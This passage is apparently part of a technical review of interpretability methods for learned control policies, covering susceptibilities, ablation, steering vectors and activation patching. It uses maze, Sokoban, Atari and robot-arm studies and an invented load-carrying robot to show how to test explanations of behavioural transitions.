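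During the first stage the mouse ignores what it sees, but the susceptibilities already separate arrangements where moving up and left can reach the cheese from those where it can't. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as a latent understanding of the maze. The separation may partly follow from how susceptibilities are defined, since the regret from an arrangement hardly varies if neither the policy nor its close neighbours reach the cheese.

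More surprisingly, a few other arrangements also stood out. The cheese in these is right beside the corner and the mouse starts on the adjoining wall, so its usual route just misses the cheese. Elliott and colleagues suspected that these arrangements help the mouse learn to seek the cheese, so they trained 100 networks without them. Only 67% reached the final stage, compared with 91% of 105 networks with ordinary training and 89% of 100 networks trained without a matching set of arrangements on the opposite side. The arrangements that stood out in the susceptibilities therefore affect a later transition. Someone who knew the maze well might have picked the same arrangements, because they make it easiest for a mouse heading for the corner to come across the cheese by accident.

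When the mouse started going to the cheese from everywhere, the susceptibilities split into two groups, one for arrangements that the earlier corner-seeking policy had already solved and one for the rest. The mouse now did equally well in both. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network kept a simple routine for the old cases and added a more complex one for the new cases.

They tested this by pushing the network's activations towards the wrong direction of travel. Directions that the susceptibilities had identified were harder to override on average, as expected if those directions have their own routine. But in networks trained with the cheese placed at random in half of the episodes, moves towards the corner were harder to override in nearly every network, including 63 of 104 in which the susceptibilities had not identified them. Susceptibilities therefore detect only some of the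 asymmetry inside these networks.

### Internal change while behaviour stays the same

All these methods look for an internal change that accompanies a change in behaviour, but the two do not always happen together. In the last stage of the mouse's training, for example, the local learning coefficient fell while the policy hardly changed. The two groups of susceptibilities also merged, and their overall spread fell to about a fifth of its earlier value. Elliott and colleagues take this as a sign that training was gradually merging the network's two routines. The resistance to overriding did not fade in the same way, so whatever became simpler in the weights did not make the network treat all directions alike.

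Liu and Borisyuk tested each of their maze agents at 36 points during training, and the results are less clear-cut. With the shortcut closed, every agent soon reached the target about as fast as it ever would, and the units' responses to position became steady at about the same time. Sensitivity to the pink wall and the separation between planned routes continued to grow long afterwards. Someone who plotted only the closed-shortcut episodes would therefore have thought the policy was finished while the network was still changing.

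The policy was still changing, because the agents were still learning to use the shortcut when it was open. By the end of training, agents that had met an open shortcut in 10% of episodes used it about half the time, while those that had met one in at least 30% used it almost always. The agents that used it most also became the most sensitive to the pink wall, although they had seen it less often. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that using a landmark builds a stronger representation of it than seeing it does. But they measured sensitivity by comparing activity in open and closed episodes, and an agent that uses the shortcut follows different paths in the two, so part of the increase could come from differences in what it observes.

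The order of events can still rule candidates out. The units' responses to position had settled while shortcut use was still rising, so further improvement in those responses can't explain the rise. Similarly, if a unit in the load-carrying robot changes only after the knees have begun to fold, it did not start the collapse, even if its average activation differs greatly between 13 and 14 kg.

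## Changing activations to test their role

Researchers can test whether a candidate component affects the policy's behaviour by removing its contribution while the network runs (ablation), adding a chosen vector to a layer (steering), or replacing activations with ones recorded in another run (activation patching). Ablation tests whether the component is necessary for a behaviour, while steering and patching usually test whether changing it is enough to change the behaviour. A component can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if two units in the load-carrying robot both carry the load signal, removing either one alone may not change how the robot moves, yet raising just one could be enough to make it crawl.

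### Changing the input is not the same test

Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for logical descriptions of when individual neurons are active in two small game-playing networks. In blackjack, neuron 28 was active mainly when the player's cards totaled 17 to 21. To test whether the neuron affects the agent's choice, they lowered the player's total from 20 to 14 while the dealer showed a 9. The neuron switched off, and the agent drew a card instead of sticking. In a moon-landing game, they moved the lander from the right of the pad to the left, which switched off neuron 5 and made the agent fire a different engine. They conclude that their explanations are causal.

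But these experiments changed the whole network's input instead of changing neuron 28 directly. Any sensible player sticks on 20 and draws on 14, so the action would have changed no matter which neuron the researchers watched. A test of neuron 28's role would keep the total at 20 and switch off only that neuron.

Judging by the published numbers, removing neuron 28 might not change the action. At a total of 20, its activation was 2.04. Its weights are 0.37 for sticking and 0.16 for drawing, so it favours sticking by 2.04 × (0.37 − 0.16), or about 0.43. If each option is valued accurately, sticking on 20 against a dealer's 9 is worth more than drawing by about 1.6 times the stake. If the agent's values are close to these, it would still stick without the neuron.

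### Ablation

To ablate a unit in the load-carrying robot's network, engineers would run the robot with a 13 kg load, at which it nearly always succeeds. At every time step, they would replace the unit's activation with a fixed value and let the rest of the network compute as usual. They would then compare the success rate with that of runs without the replacement.

The effect of fixing a unit's activation depends on the value chosen. Suppose the activation always lies between 4.9 and 5.1. Setting it to zero changes the next layer's input about 25 times as much as moving the unit across its full natural range would, so the robot might fall only because the next layer has never received such an input. Setting the activation to its average of 5.0 removes only its variation. Engineers can also insert values drawn at random from other runs, which keeps the usual spread but breaks the link with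 the current situation.

Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play Atari games while the image-processing layers kept their random starting weights, then ablated units by setting them to zero. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21, only 3 of the 64 units in one network's first trained layer were active. The network scored +15.2 when intact, +14.8 with the other 61 units set to zero, and −21 with the three active units set to zero. It therefore needs at least one of those three units to play well.

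A network does not always need its active units. In Freeway, a player can earn about 65% of the best score by always pressing "up" to cross the road, without looking at the screen. One network scored 22.0 with its four active units and 21.9 without them. Another fell from 20.8 to zero without its five active units, so counting active units would not have shown which network needed them.

Ablation is also uninformative when the intact network already has the lowest possible score. Norton removed the active units at points throughout training, and the networks scored −21 every time from 5 million steps onward. He takes this as a sign that the small group of essential units forms before performance improves. But at 5 million steps, two of the three networks already scored −21 when intact. The evidence is better from 15 million steps, when the intact networks scored between −10 and −14. In one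 of them, the score then jumped from −5.3 at 30 million steps to +12.6 at 50 million while the number of active units stayed at 11, so a change in that number can't explain the jump.

### The Pong unit that hardly distinguished actions

Another of Norton's Pong networks also had three active units, and he used the Fisher ratio to measure how well each one separated the possible actions. This ratio compares how much a unit's average activation differs between actions with how much its activation varies within each action. Two units had ratios of 0.72 and 0.80. The third, neuron 54, had a ratio of 0.014, so a search for units that distinguish actions would have missed it. But setting it to zero lowered the score from +19.4 to +7.4.

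Norton points out that neuron 54 correlates with the network's estimate of its expected return, and concludes that it encodes this value rather than the action. This explanation is incomplete because the value estimate guides training but doesn't choose moves during play. The neuron must also affect the actions in some way.

Perhaps it matters only in combination with the other two. In Pong, the right move depends on whether the ball is above or below the paddle. Suppose one unit tracks the height of the ball and another the height of the paddle, and the ball is equally often above and below the paddle at every paddle height. The paddle unit then has the same average activation for "up" and "down", so its Fisher ratio is zero, but the network can't determine the right move without it.

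Alternatively, neuron 54 may have a high average activation, in which case setting it to zero could have pushed the next layer out of its normal range. Holding the neuron at its average would help distinguish these explanations. If the score fell just as far, it would depend on how the neuron's activation varies, not only on its average. The result also comes from a single trained network.

To explain a transition, engineers should repeat the ablation across the whole range of loads, because a policy can need a component that doesn't cause the transition. For example, cutting the signal to a knee motor would make the load-carrying robot fall at any load, but wouldn't explain why it starts to crawl at 9 kg. If a candidate carries the load signal that triggers the crawl, holding it at its average value for 5 kg should have little effect at 5 kg, but should keep the robot trotting at 9 kg and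 above.

### Steering with a vector

Steering adds a vector $v$ to a layer's activations $h$,

$$h' = h + c\,v,$$

where $c$ sets the strength. Researchers can take $v$ from the difference between two average activations or from the weights of a probe, or they can calculate which direction would most increase some desired output.

Steering can test a numerical prediction about a transition. Suppose a signal in the robot's network rises by 0.05 for every kilogram, and the robot starts to crawl when the signal reaches its usual level for 9 kg. Adding 0.10 to the signal at every step should then make the robot crawl from 7 kg, and subtracting 0.10 should keep it from crawling until 11 kg. This would be much better evidence than a change of gait alone, because many disturbances could make a robot slow down or stumble, but few would move the threshold by the predicted amount in both directions.

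*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of steering in a learned policy. The network it studied had learned to find cheese that was always near the top-right corner of a maze. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that corresponds to the layout of the maze. The researchers inspected these grids and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was.

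They then set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in one of these channels, to +5.5, and the agent often went to the matching part of the maze. Next, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and calculated the average probability per step that the agent would walk straight there. In 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to its location. They chose 5.5 by trying different values on one maze, so the edit could be stronger than the signal that real cheese produces.

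The maze network is a good subject for a transition study because its weights are frozen and it switches between two goals. Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict which goal it would pursue and were right in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The agent's straight-line distance from the cheese helped predict its choice even after they controlled for path length. Researchers could move the cheese away one square at a time, find the distance at which the agent stops pursuing it, and check whether editing an activation stops having an effect at the same distance.

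### Altering a plan in Sokoban

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used steering to test whether an agent acts on plans decoded from its memory. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. Each of its three recurrent layers stores 32 numbers for every square. Linear probes could predict from these numbers whether the agent would later step onto a square, whether it would later push a box off it, and the direction of the next such step or push. They did far better than probes given only the visible board.

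They then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. To redirect the agent, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. They repeated the "never" edit at every step, and the direction edit until the agent or box had moved on. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

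The experiment used 200 levels in which the edit had to redirect the agent and 200 in which it had to redirect a box. Each set had 25 designs in eight orientations. Random vectors of similar length served as a control. The table gives averages over five separately trained or randomly generated probes.

| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random |
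|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors redirected the agent surprisingly often. In the third layer, their success rates averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of the five must have worked in more than two-thirds of the levels. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance on the short route makes the agent take the only alternative. The best evidence is therefore the box test in the third layer, where the trained vectors succeeded 80.6% of the time and the random ones almost never did. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also changes with the route.

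This is strong evidence that the agent uses the decoded plans, but not that it switches plans at a sharp threshold. To test for a threshold, researchers could lengthen the short route one square at a time until the agent chooses the other route without edits to its activations. If the plan causes the choice, the decoded plan should switch at the same length, and weaker edits should be enough to change the route near that length.

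### Activation patching

In activation patching, researchers record a component's activations in one run, insert them at the corresponding point in a second run, and check whether the behaviour moves towards that of the first. The inserted activations are at least ones the network produced itself, unlike a value such as +5.5 that someone picked by hand.

Mini and colleagues also tried this with their 11 cheese channels in 200 mazes. When they inserted activations from a maze with the cheese in a different place, the agent's most likely action at a key junction changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, it changed in 11%. The second figure is a control that measures effects of the replacement unrelated to the cheese's location. Even a perfect edit might not reach 100%, since two cheese locations often require the same turn.

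Patching can also show what a recurrent network remembers. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* tests agents in a maze of 10 by 10 cells, where they see only the 3 by 3 cells around them. The agents keep their hidden state between attempts at the same maze, and typically need about 250 steps to explore it and settle on a good route. Agents that start with a hidden state taken from an agent that has already settled typically need about 50 steps.

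To find out which part of the hidden state mattered, they used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in the hidden state that correlate most strongly with features of the route. When they inserted the settled state again but randomised everything except the top directions, the typical time was still about 50 steps. When they randomised only the top directions, it went back to about 250.

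That last condition is a negative control that makes the result much more convincing. If the agents had benefited only from starting with a realistic-looking hidden state, keeping most of it intact should have preserved some of the advantage. Together, the two conditions are evidence that these directions store what an agent has learned about a maze. However, the test covers only one type of recurrent network, one training method and one task. The figures of 50 and 250 are the peaks of distributions, so a group of agents could have taken much longer. Inserting a settled state from a different maze would be a further control. If that helped just as much, the directions would contain something more general than a route.

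### Edits in a closed loop

Because a policy's actions change what it observes next, an edit at one step can affect every later activation. In a walking policy, an edit lasting a fiftieth of a second may leave almost every unit with a different value from the unedited run after a few strides. Researchers should measure an edit's immediate effect separately from its effect on the whole run. To measure the immediate effect, they can give the network the same observation with and without the edit and compare the actions.

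The closed loop can also undo an edit. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* reports that a settled agent soon returned to its usual cycle after its hidden state was disturbed. A component may therefore matter even if editing it for one step has no lasting effect. Repeating the edit at every step prevents this recovery, but feedback may still hide the component's role. For example, ablating a unit that helps a robot lift its foot might make the foot drag, but the sensors would register this and other units could then lift the foot higher. The robot would still cross the floor, even though the unit normally contributes to every stride.

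Another problem is that edited activations may never occur naturally. In the load-carrying robot, a unit that responds to sagging knees and one that responds to body tilt might always activate together. Raising just one unit's activation creates a combination that the later layers never received in training, so the robot might fall only because the edit disrupted the network. Patching a single unit can create the same problem, even though each activation value comes from a real run.

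Researchers can check an edit by making equally large edits in random directions, as Bush and colleagues did. They can also compare the edited vector's distance from the nearest recorded vector with the usual distance between recorded vectors. A patch that passes both checks can still produce the expected behaviour through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

### Instructions that lose their effect

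In *Causeway*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a failure that depends on where a robot's hand is. A robot arm starts one household task and is then told to do a different one. All three policies they tested could do the second task almost every time from its normal starting position, but completed it in only 3% to 26% of attempts after a change of instruction.

To see why, the researchers kept the observation fixed, changed the instruction, and measured how much the next movement changed. As the hand approached the first object, the instruction's effect on the movement shrank to between a tenth and a hundredth of its earlier size. The network's encoding of the text still changed, but it hardly affected the movement any more. The researchers describe a decline but do not locate a threshold. Testing more closely spaced hand positions could show whether the effect disappears suddenly.

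They then steered the network. They chose a hand position from which demonstrations of the new task usually continue, and let $J$ measure how far the planned movement goes in that direction. From the gradient of $J$, they calculated the change in activations that would increase it fastest:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla J}{\lVert \nabla J \rVert},$$

where α sets the strength. They recalculated the direction as the arm moved, with similar terms for the hand's orientation and grip. Once the hand was close to the chosen position, they stopped editing and let the policy finish the task.

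The table shows success rates averaged over 71 pairs of tasks and three switching times. The control added the difference between the network's activations under the two instructions, at the same place in the network.

| Policy | New instruction only | Instruction-difference vector | Gradient-derived vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 26.0% | 25.0% | 61.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.4% | 0.8% | 64.5% |
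| GR00T N1.5 | 9.9% | 4.6% | 47.5% |

When the instruction changed just before the grasp, the gradient-derived vector raised the success of a physical arm running π0.5 from 5 to 33 of 35 attempts.

The control rules out that any instruction-related push would have worked. But the gradient-derived vector is constructed to produce the desired movement. Restoring the response with it shows that the later layers can still produce the movement, but doesn't show what normally stops the instruction from doing so. The vector also specifies where the hand should go, which the new instruction does not.

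Another test suggests that the hand's position causes most of the problem. When the researchers placed OpenVLA-OFT's hand at a suitable starting position for the new task, without editing any activations, the policy succeeded 79.2% of the time. The edit may therefore work mainly by returning the hand to a familiar position, which would make it a useful repair but only a partial explanation of the failure. To find where in the network the instruction loses its effect, researchers could take activations recorded when the hand is far from the object, patch them in one layer at a time when the hand is close, and see which patches make the movement depend on the instruction again.

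### Changed representations and the ones a policy uses

Changing an input can greatly alter a network's activations while barely affecting its actions, or the reverse. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, measured changes in both activations and actions in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 recorded moments from simulated household tasks and altered only the written instruction. They replaced words with synonyms or more general terms, reversed directions such as "left" and "right", named objects that weren't there, or deleted the instruction.

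For patching, they ran the network with the altered instruction and inserted activations from the original run, one layer at a time. They worked in the part of the network that generates the movements. The effect of a patch was

$$E = M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{altered}},$$

where $M$ is the error in the predicted movement compared with the original demonstration. A negative value should mean that the original activations helped. Their discussion of some negative effects seems to assume the opposite, so the sizes of the effects are safer to interpret than the signs.

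The study measured how much the activations changed using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar the activations for different inputs are to one another before and after the alteration. In GR00T N1.7, reversing directions had some of the largest effects on the predicted movement but left CKA almost unchanged. Deleting the instruction changed CKA the most. A researcher who ranked alterations by CKA alone would therefore have overlooked one that strongly affected the movement. π0.5 did not clearly show the same mismatch.

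Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that direction words have very similar representations, so a small change in activations has a large effect. The mismatch may also come partly from CKA itself. Suppose one direction in the activations is +1 for "left" and −1 for "right". Reversing every instruction swaps the signs but preserves the similarities between inputs, so CKA would not change at all, even if the arm then moved the wrong way.

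Using recorded moments avoids the problems of a closed loop, but no robot acted on the altered predictions, so the study doesn't show how success would change. The error is always measured against the original demonstration, so a policy that correctly obeyed a reversed instruction would also have a large error. The results therefore show that direction words influence the predicted movement, but they don't show that the policy understands those words.

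Patching needs a new run of the network for every component, so the researchers also tested a cheaper approximation called attribution patching. It estimates the effect of every component at once by multiplying the difference between the original and altered activations by a gradient:

$$E \approx (a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{altered}}) \cdot \nabla_a M.$$

In GR00T N1.7, these estimates agreed closely with full patching, with a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, the correlation was only 0.089.

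Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of full patching, can miss important components at sharp transitions. Suppose a signal in a load-carrying robot rises from 0.40 at 13 kg to 0.90 at 14 kg, and a later unit switches on when the signal passes 0.42. At 0.90, a slight change in the signal doesn't affect the later unit, so the gradient is zero and attribution patching predicts no effect. Full patching would return the signal to 0.40 and switch the unit off. Attribution patching can save time when a network has thousands of components, but researchers should check its results with full patching before ruling out any component.

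### Patching across a threshold

None of these experiments inserts activations from one side of a measured threshold into runs on the other side. To see how such an experiment could work, suppose the load-carrying robot's engineers suspect that a direction $d$ in the hidden state, scaled to length 1, causes the collapse between 13 and 14 kg.

1. Record the hidden state in 100 successful runs at 13 kg. Calculate the average value $a$ along $d$ at each point in the stride.
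2. Make 100 new runs at 14 kg. At every time step, set the value along $d$ to the one recorded for the same point in the stride: $h' = h + (a - d \cdot h)\,d$. Leave the rest of the hidden state alone.
3. Measure the share of the lost performance that returns:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{14}}{p_{13} - p_{14}}.$$

The robot succeeds in 95% of unpatched runs at 13 kg and 10% at 14 kg. If it succeeds in 61% of patched runs, $R$ is (61 − 10)/(95 − 10), or 60%. With 100 runs in each condition, the 95% interval is roughly 48% to 72%.

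Matching patches by point in the stride matters because the two robots soon get out of step. Half a second into a run, one may be lifting a leg that the other is putting down, and a patch matched by clock time would then disrupt even a good gait.

Patching only the suspected direction is also important. If the engineers replaced the whole hidden state at every step, and the actions depended only on that state, the robot would repeat the movements of the 13 kg run without responding to its sensors. Any success would show that those movements can carry 14 kg, but it wouldn't identify a component.

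The engineers would also need controls. Inserting values from other 14 kg runs, or making equally large edits in random directions, should barely restore performance. They could also patch values from 14 kg runs into 13 kg runs to see whether the change is enough to cause a collapse. It is easy to make the robot fall, so this result would count as evidence only if random edits of the same size left it standing.

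The change of gait between 8 and 9 kg would be easier to study because the robot succeeds with both gaits. Here the outcome is the share of runs in which it trots, which is 97% at 8 kg and 4% at 9 kg. If patching the load signal from 8 kg into runs at 9 kg made the robot trot in 90% of them, $R$ would be about 92%, and the engineers could be fairly sure that the patch hadn't just broken its gait. Patching only the first stride in some runs and only later strides in others would show whether the signal starts the crawl or also keeps it going.

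A value of $R$ close to zero is harder to interpret. The direction may play no part, or several components may have to change together before the robot recovers. The limit may also be physical, in which case no change to the activations will keep the robot upright.

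## Testing an explanation against its rivals

A patch that gets a failing robot walking again is evidence that the patched activations matter, but it doesn't show why the collapse happens at one load rather than another. Several explanations may predict that the same patch will work.

### Four tests of an explanation

Once a mechanistic explanation of a transition has named a component, it should pass four tests:

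1. The component's activity tracks the change in behaviour over the whole range of the varied parameter, not only at two neighbouring values.
2. Ablating the component removes the behaviour. If a load signal makes a robot crawl, the robot should keep trotting without it.
3. Patching the component's activations from one side of the threshold into runs on the other side restores the behaviour.
4. The explanation predicts where the threshold will move when engineers alter something else, such as the strength of the motors.

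A wrong explanation can easily pass tracking, ablation and patching tests. A unit's activity may change with the drop in performance without causing it, and ablating or patching the unit may disrupt the network generally or affect performance through a route the network does not normally use.

A new threshold is harder to predict correctly by accident because the prediction is a specific number. Suppose an explanation implies that a collapse at 2.1 kg will move to 2.4 kg, and the engineers accept any result within 0.1 kg of that. If the explanation is wrong, the collapse might end up anywhere between 1.6 and 3.0 kg. It would land in the accepted range about one time in seven, and two independent predictions would both succeed about one time in 49. The test only works if the engineers write the number down beforehand and choose an alteration that they didn't use to find the component. The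 rival explanations must also predict different results for that alteration.

### A collapse between 2.0 and 2.2 kg

An invented case shows how the rivals can be told apart. A small four-legged robot weighs 5 kg, and its engineers trained it with loads of up to 1.5 kg. It crosses a course of 40 strides in 95% of runs with a 2.0 kg load and in 10% with 2.2 kg, so the collapse comes at about 2.1 kg. The engineers consider four explanations:

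- The knee motors reach their torque limit when the robot and its load together weigh 7.1 kg.
- The network's internal estimate of the load rises correctly up to 1.6 kg and then levels off. The robot copes with an estimate that is up to 0.5 kg too low, but no more.
- The attractor that produces the walking rhythm disappears from the network at 2.1 kg. Once the network has left this rhythm, it returns to it only below 1.7 kg.
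- Each stride gets a little riskier as the load grows, and the risk compounds over 40 strides.

The engineers plan four tests. First, a reference controller that receives the true load will walk the same robot with 2.2 kg. Second, they will patch the network by replacing activations during runs at 2.2 kg. Third, they will reverse the sweep, starting with a heavy load and letting sand out of the box during the run. A loose harness will catch the robot whenever it falls and put it back on its feet without resetting the network. Finally, they will raise the motors' torque limit by 10% in a simulator.

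| Explanation | Reference controller at 2.2 kg | Patching at 2.2 kg | Reversed sweep | Motors 10% stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor saturation | Fails, unless it finds an easier posture | Little or no recovery | Walks again at about 2.1 kg | Collapse moves to about 2.8 kg |
| Saturated load estimate | Succeeds | Recovers if the estimate is raised by 0.3 kg, but not with values from 2.0 kg | Walks again at about 2.1 kg | Collapse stays at about 2.1 kg |
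| Bifurcation in the network | Succeeds | Recovers with values from 2.0 kg while the patch lasts | Walks again only at about 1.7 kg | Collapse stays at about 2.1 kg |
| Compounding error | Succeeds if its strides are more reliable | Partial recovery at best | Falls become rarer below about 2.1 kg | Collapse stays at about 2.1 kg |

The 2.8 kg figure is the total weight the motors can carry after a 10% increase, from 7.1 to 7.8 kg, minus the robot's own 5 kg. If the collapse moved only to 2.3 kg, the motors would be the limit at 2.1 kg, but some other limit would cause the collapse at 2.3 kg. The other three explanations predict no change, because they imply that the motors never reached the original limit.

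The saturated estimate is stuck at 1.6 kg for both the 2.0 and 2.2 kg loads, so patching it from one load to the other changes nothing. Subtracting average activations on the two sides of the threshold wouldn't reveal the saturation either. The engineers would notice it only if they plotted the estimate against the true load from zero upwards and saw it level off well before the robot failed. The collapse tracks the gap between the estimate and the true load, which no activation needs to represent.

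This explanation also predicts its own shifts in the threshold. If the engineers add 0.3 kg to the estimate once it has levelled off, the collapse should move from 2.1 to 2.4 kg. If they cap the estimate at 1.2 kg, the collapse should move down to 1.7 kg. Testing both directions is worthwhile because a higher estimate might help for an unrelated reason, such as making the legs stiffer.

Even before these tests, compounding seems unlikely to explain the transition by itself because, as with the earlier robot, the risk per stride would have to rise more than fortyfold. It might still contribute. If the risk at 2.2 kg is the same on every stride, shortening the course to 10 strides should raise the success rate from 10% to 56%. If most robots fall within the first few strides, the shorter course will barely raise the success rate.

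The engineers should begin with the reference controller and the stronger motors, since neither test requires access to the network and together they can show whether it makes sense to look for the cause there. A failure of the reference controller would be harder to interpret than a success, because the controller may be worse than the policy, as it was in the underwater hatch study when the motor commands arrived late.

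### A threshold in how far back a gate can look

The engineers in this example have to find the component responsible. In *Mechanistic Foundations of Goal-Directed Control*, Lago (2026) instead built the component in and studied the conditions under which it learns its function. The work models how infants learn to control their movements. A simulated agent uses a two-jointed arm, which it can sense but not see, to move a cursor along a line to a goal.

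The agent has two control routes. The reactive route responds to the present situation, while the prospective route uses a learned model of the arm to simulate several steps ahead. A gate chooses between them. The tasks range from low demand, with a distant goal and a loose tolerance, to high demand, with a close goal and a tight tolerance. A well-trained gate should favour the prospective route when demand is low and the reactive route when it is high.

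The varied parameter is the context window $k$, the number of recent steps the gate can use. The outcome measure is separation, which is how much the gate's confidence (from 0 to 1) varies with the demand of the task.

| Context window (steps) | Separation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.010 |
| 8 | 0.045 |
| 16 | 0.113 |
| 32 | 0.192 |
| 64, 128 and 256 | 0.198 |

With a window of 4 steps or fewer, the gate doesn't arbitrate between the routes. With 32 steps it separates them fully, and longer windows add almost nothing. Lago calls this a sharp threshold, but the change looks more gradual in the numbers. Between 4 and 16 steps, each extra step adds nearly the same amount of separation, about 0.009. Separation rises from 10% to 90% of its maximum between about 5 and 29 steps. *Mechanistic Foundations of Goal-Directed Control* describes the gate's confidence as growing with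 the logarithm of the window length $k$ above 8 steps, although the values in its table level off at 64.

Lago's explanation is that the gate must take in a whole prospective movement, which lasts about 10 steps. This predicts a threshold at a window of about 10 steps. The results are compatible with that, but Lago tested no windows between 8 and 16 steps, and some separation is already present at 8. A more demanding test, which Lago did not run, would vary the length of the movement. If the explanation is right, doubling the movement to 20 steps should shift the whole curve to windows about twice as long.

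Two other checks address rival explanations. The gate's number of attention layers matters much less than the window. Separation is 0.164 with one layer, 0.192 with two and 0.195 with three. The learning rate matters more. If it is too low, the gate never forms, and if it is too high, the reactive strategy doesn't form and the prospective one is unstable. Lago reports that the threshold in $k$ does not depend on the learning rate, but this can apply only to rates at which a gate forms.

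The most useful result for anyone testing explanations concerns a formula that fits the gate's behaviour but can't do its job. In a separate experiment on how the gate learns which object it controls, its confidence starts at 0.5 and approaches a final value $c_\infty$ roughly as an exponential moving average would:

$$c(t) = c_\infty - (c_\infty - 0.5)\,e^{-(t-\tau)/k},$$

where $t$ is the training time in epochs and τ is the epoch at which the gate begins to commit. With a window of 32, half of the remaining gap closes every 22 epochs. The fit is close at that window size. But when Lago replaced the gate with a moving average, separation fell from 0.192 to 0.0006.

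A formula can therefore describe how a component changes over time without describing what it computes. However, the replacement test is easy to fail because the moving average does not receive task demand as an input and so cannot respond to it. The result rules out this one formula, but a simple rule that did receive task demand would be a more serious rival.

Lago designed the gate, specifying its inputs and its place between the two routes, and trained it while a separate program supplied the correct actions. The study is good evidence about when a purpose-built component starts to work, but it provides no evidence that an ordinary policy, trained only on reward, would develop such a gate, or that researchers could find one if it did.

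### Predicting a failure, fixing it and measuring the result

*When Does Reward Teach State?* comes closer to a full cycle of prediction and test. Its agents must steer a hidden automaton, a machine that moves between a few states in response to symbols. The agent chooses the symbol on about half of the steps, and the other symbols are random. It sees every symbol but never the state, and it earns a reward only if the automaton ends in an accepting state.

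The study predicts failure from the machine's rules, before any training. In a permutation automaton, each symbol sends different states to different next states. One example is a machine that tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, since a 1 always swaps the two states and a 0 leaves them unchanged. The agent has to keep count from the beginning. A machine that tracks only the latest symbol also has two states, but earlier symbols don't affect its current state, so a very short memory is enough.

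The rule predicted that agents would rarely learn to represent the state of a permutation automaton. The test used 153 new, randomly generated automata, with five training runs on each. An agent counted as failing if a linear probe on its activations achieved less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state. Agents failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata. They also failed on 20 of the 50 others, so the rule predicts failure more reliably than success. The networks could represent the states, since the same type of network learned them when trained directly on the correct answers.

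A possible reason is that later random symbols hide the effect of early choices. In the even-or-odd machine, one random symbol makes both final states equally likely, whatever the agent did before. If the agent controls half of the steps and ignores later symbols when it chooses, an early choice affects its chance of reward only if it controls every remaining step. With ten steps left, the probability of that is about one in a thousand, so the reward provides almost no information about which early choices were good.

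The study tested several remedies on a machine that tracks the remainder of a binary number after division by 5. Reward is a share of the best achievable, and the probe's accuracy is in percentage points above the accuracy of always guessing the most common state.

| Change to the task | Reward | Probe accuracy above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 17 points |
| An action that leaves the state unchanged | 0.89 | 27 points |
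| An observation that reveals the state on 10% of steps | 0.90 | 38 points |
| The same observation, plus training to predict it | 0.93 | 47 points |

The last combination does as well as training the network on the true state. But each average comes from only three to five training runs, and results on the unchanged task vary widely. In another part of the study, five runs on the same task had an average reward of 0.72, not 0.50. Using that figure as the baseline would roughly halve the improvement.

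Some remedies are also better evidence about the cause than others. Showing an agent the state should help regardless of what stopped it from learning the state, so this success hardly favours one explanation over another. A more specific experiment left the observations unchanged and rewarded the agent at every step according to how much that step had changed the chance of success. On the even-or-odd machine, the probe then scored 30 points above guessing, compared with 1 to 20 points for four training recipes without the extra reward. This result would be expected if the problem was weak information about early choices.

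Predicting a threshold would be an even stronger test of the explanation. The agent controlled half of the steps in all of these experiments. Raising that share should preserve more information about early choices, and the explanation ought to predict how the share needed for learning depends on episode length. Learning may also improve sharply as the observations reveal the state more often, since it was much better when they did so 10% of the time than when they never did. No rate in between was tested, so the width of any transition is unknown.

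### Following instructions or replaying a movement

Some rival explanations make the same predictions in ordinary tests. If a soup can is always in the same place, a robot arm that reaches it may be locating the can by sight, or it may have learned to reach to that place. The underwater policy that failed when its hatch moved by 4 cm raised the same question. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations by patching whole runs.

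The researchers recorded a policy's activations while it performed task A in scene A. They then gave it scene B and the instruction for task B, and replaced its activations at every time step with the recorded ones. They reasoned that a policy with a general concept of its task would use the new scene to find the right object, while one that replays coordinates would repeat the movement from task A.

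Grant and colleagues tested five policies that take images and written instructions as input. At each step, they measured how similar the robot's action was to the action from each of the two original runs, and left out steps where the two similarities were nearly equal. The override rate is the share of the remaining steps on which the robot's action was closer to the one from task A.

| Policy | Override rate | Success at task B |
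|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 5.0% |
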